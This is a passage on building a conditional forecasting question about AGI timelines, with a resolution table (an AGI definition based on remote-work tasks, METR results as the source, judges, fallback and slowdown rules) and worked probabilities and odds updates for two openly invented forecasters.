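| Meaning of AGI | One AI system completes at least 90% of 200 remote-work assignments to the standard employers expect of a competent employee, at no more than the employee's cost. The judges draw the assignments at random from a broad range of occupations, and each takes a person between a day and a month. |
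| Source | For the condition, METR's published results. For the outcome, a trial that the judges commission. |
| Judges | One person named by each side and a third chosen by those two. They decide by majority and publish their reasons. |
| Fallback | If METR has not published such a test by the end of 2027, the judges use a comparable one from a body that no AI developer owns, or commission one by 31 March 2028. If they cannot, both questions are void. |
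| Corrections | The judges accept corrections for 60 days after a result appears, and none after that. |
| Deliberate slowdown | If laws or agreements stop the leading companies from training more capable models, the 2032 deadline moves back by the length of the stop. |
| Type of forecast | What the result would show about the world, not only what it would cause. |

Without the fallback, a condition can fail just because nobody ran the test. The rule on slowdowns is there because the question is about how hard AGI is, and a treaty would not make AGI any harder.

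Next, each side publishes its probabilities. These belong to two invented forecasters.

| | Short timelines | Long timelines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI meets the condition | 60% | 20% | |
| AGI by the deadline, as of now | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| AGI if the condition is met | 80% | 26% | 54 points |
| AGI if it is not met | 55% | 6% | 49 points |

Each set of numbers is consistent, and the gap shrinks whichever way the test turns out. By the squared-change method, the condition is worth about 7% of the maximum to both forecasters. (The logarithmic formula gives 6% for the first and 9% for the second.)

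Other news will probably move the forecasters from 70% and 10% before the test happens, so they should promise a change in their odds instead of a final number. If the AI meets the condition, the first forecaster multiplies their odds by 1.7 and the second by 3.2. If it does not, the first multiplies by 0.52 and the second by 0.57. Each applies the factor to the odds they hold just before the result, unless other news has already revealed it.

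The result would also be evidence about the forecasters' judgement. A pass would favour the first forecaster by three to one, and a failure would favour the second by two to one.

It is easy to invent forecasters whose views converge, but real ones may give less convenient numbers. Before publishing a pair of questions like this, question writers should ask a few people on each side for their probabilities. If both sides expect the same result from the test, the result will not bring them closer on average, and the writers should look for another condition.
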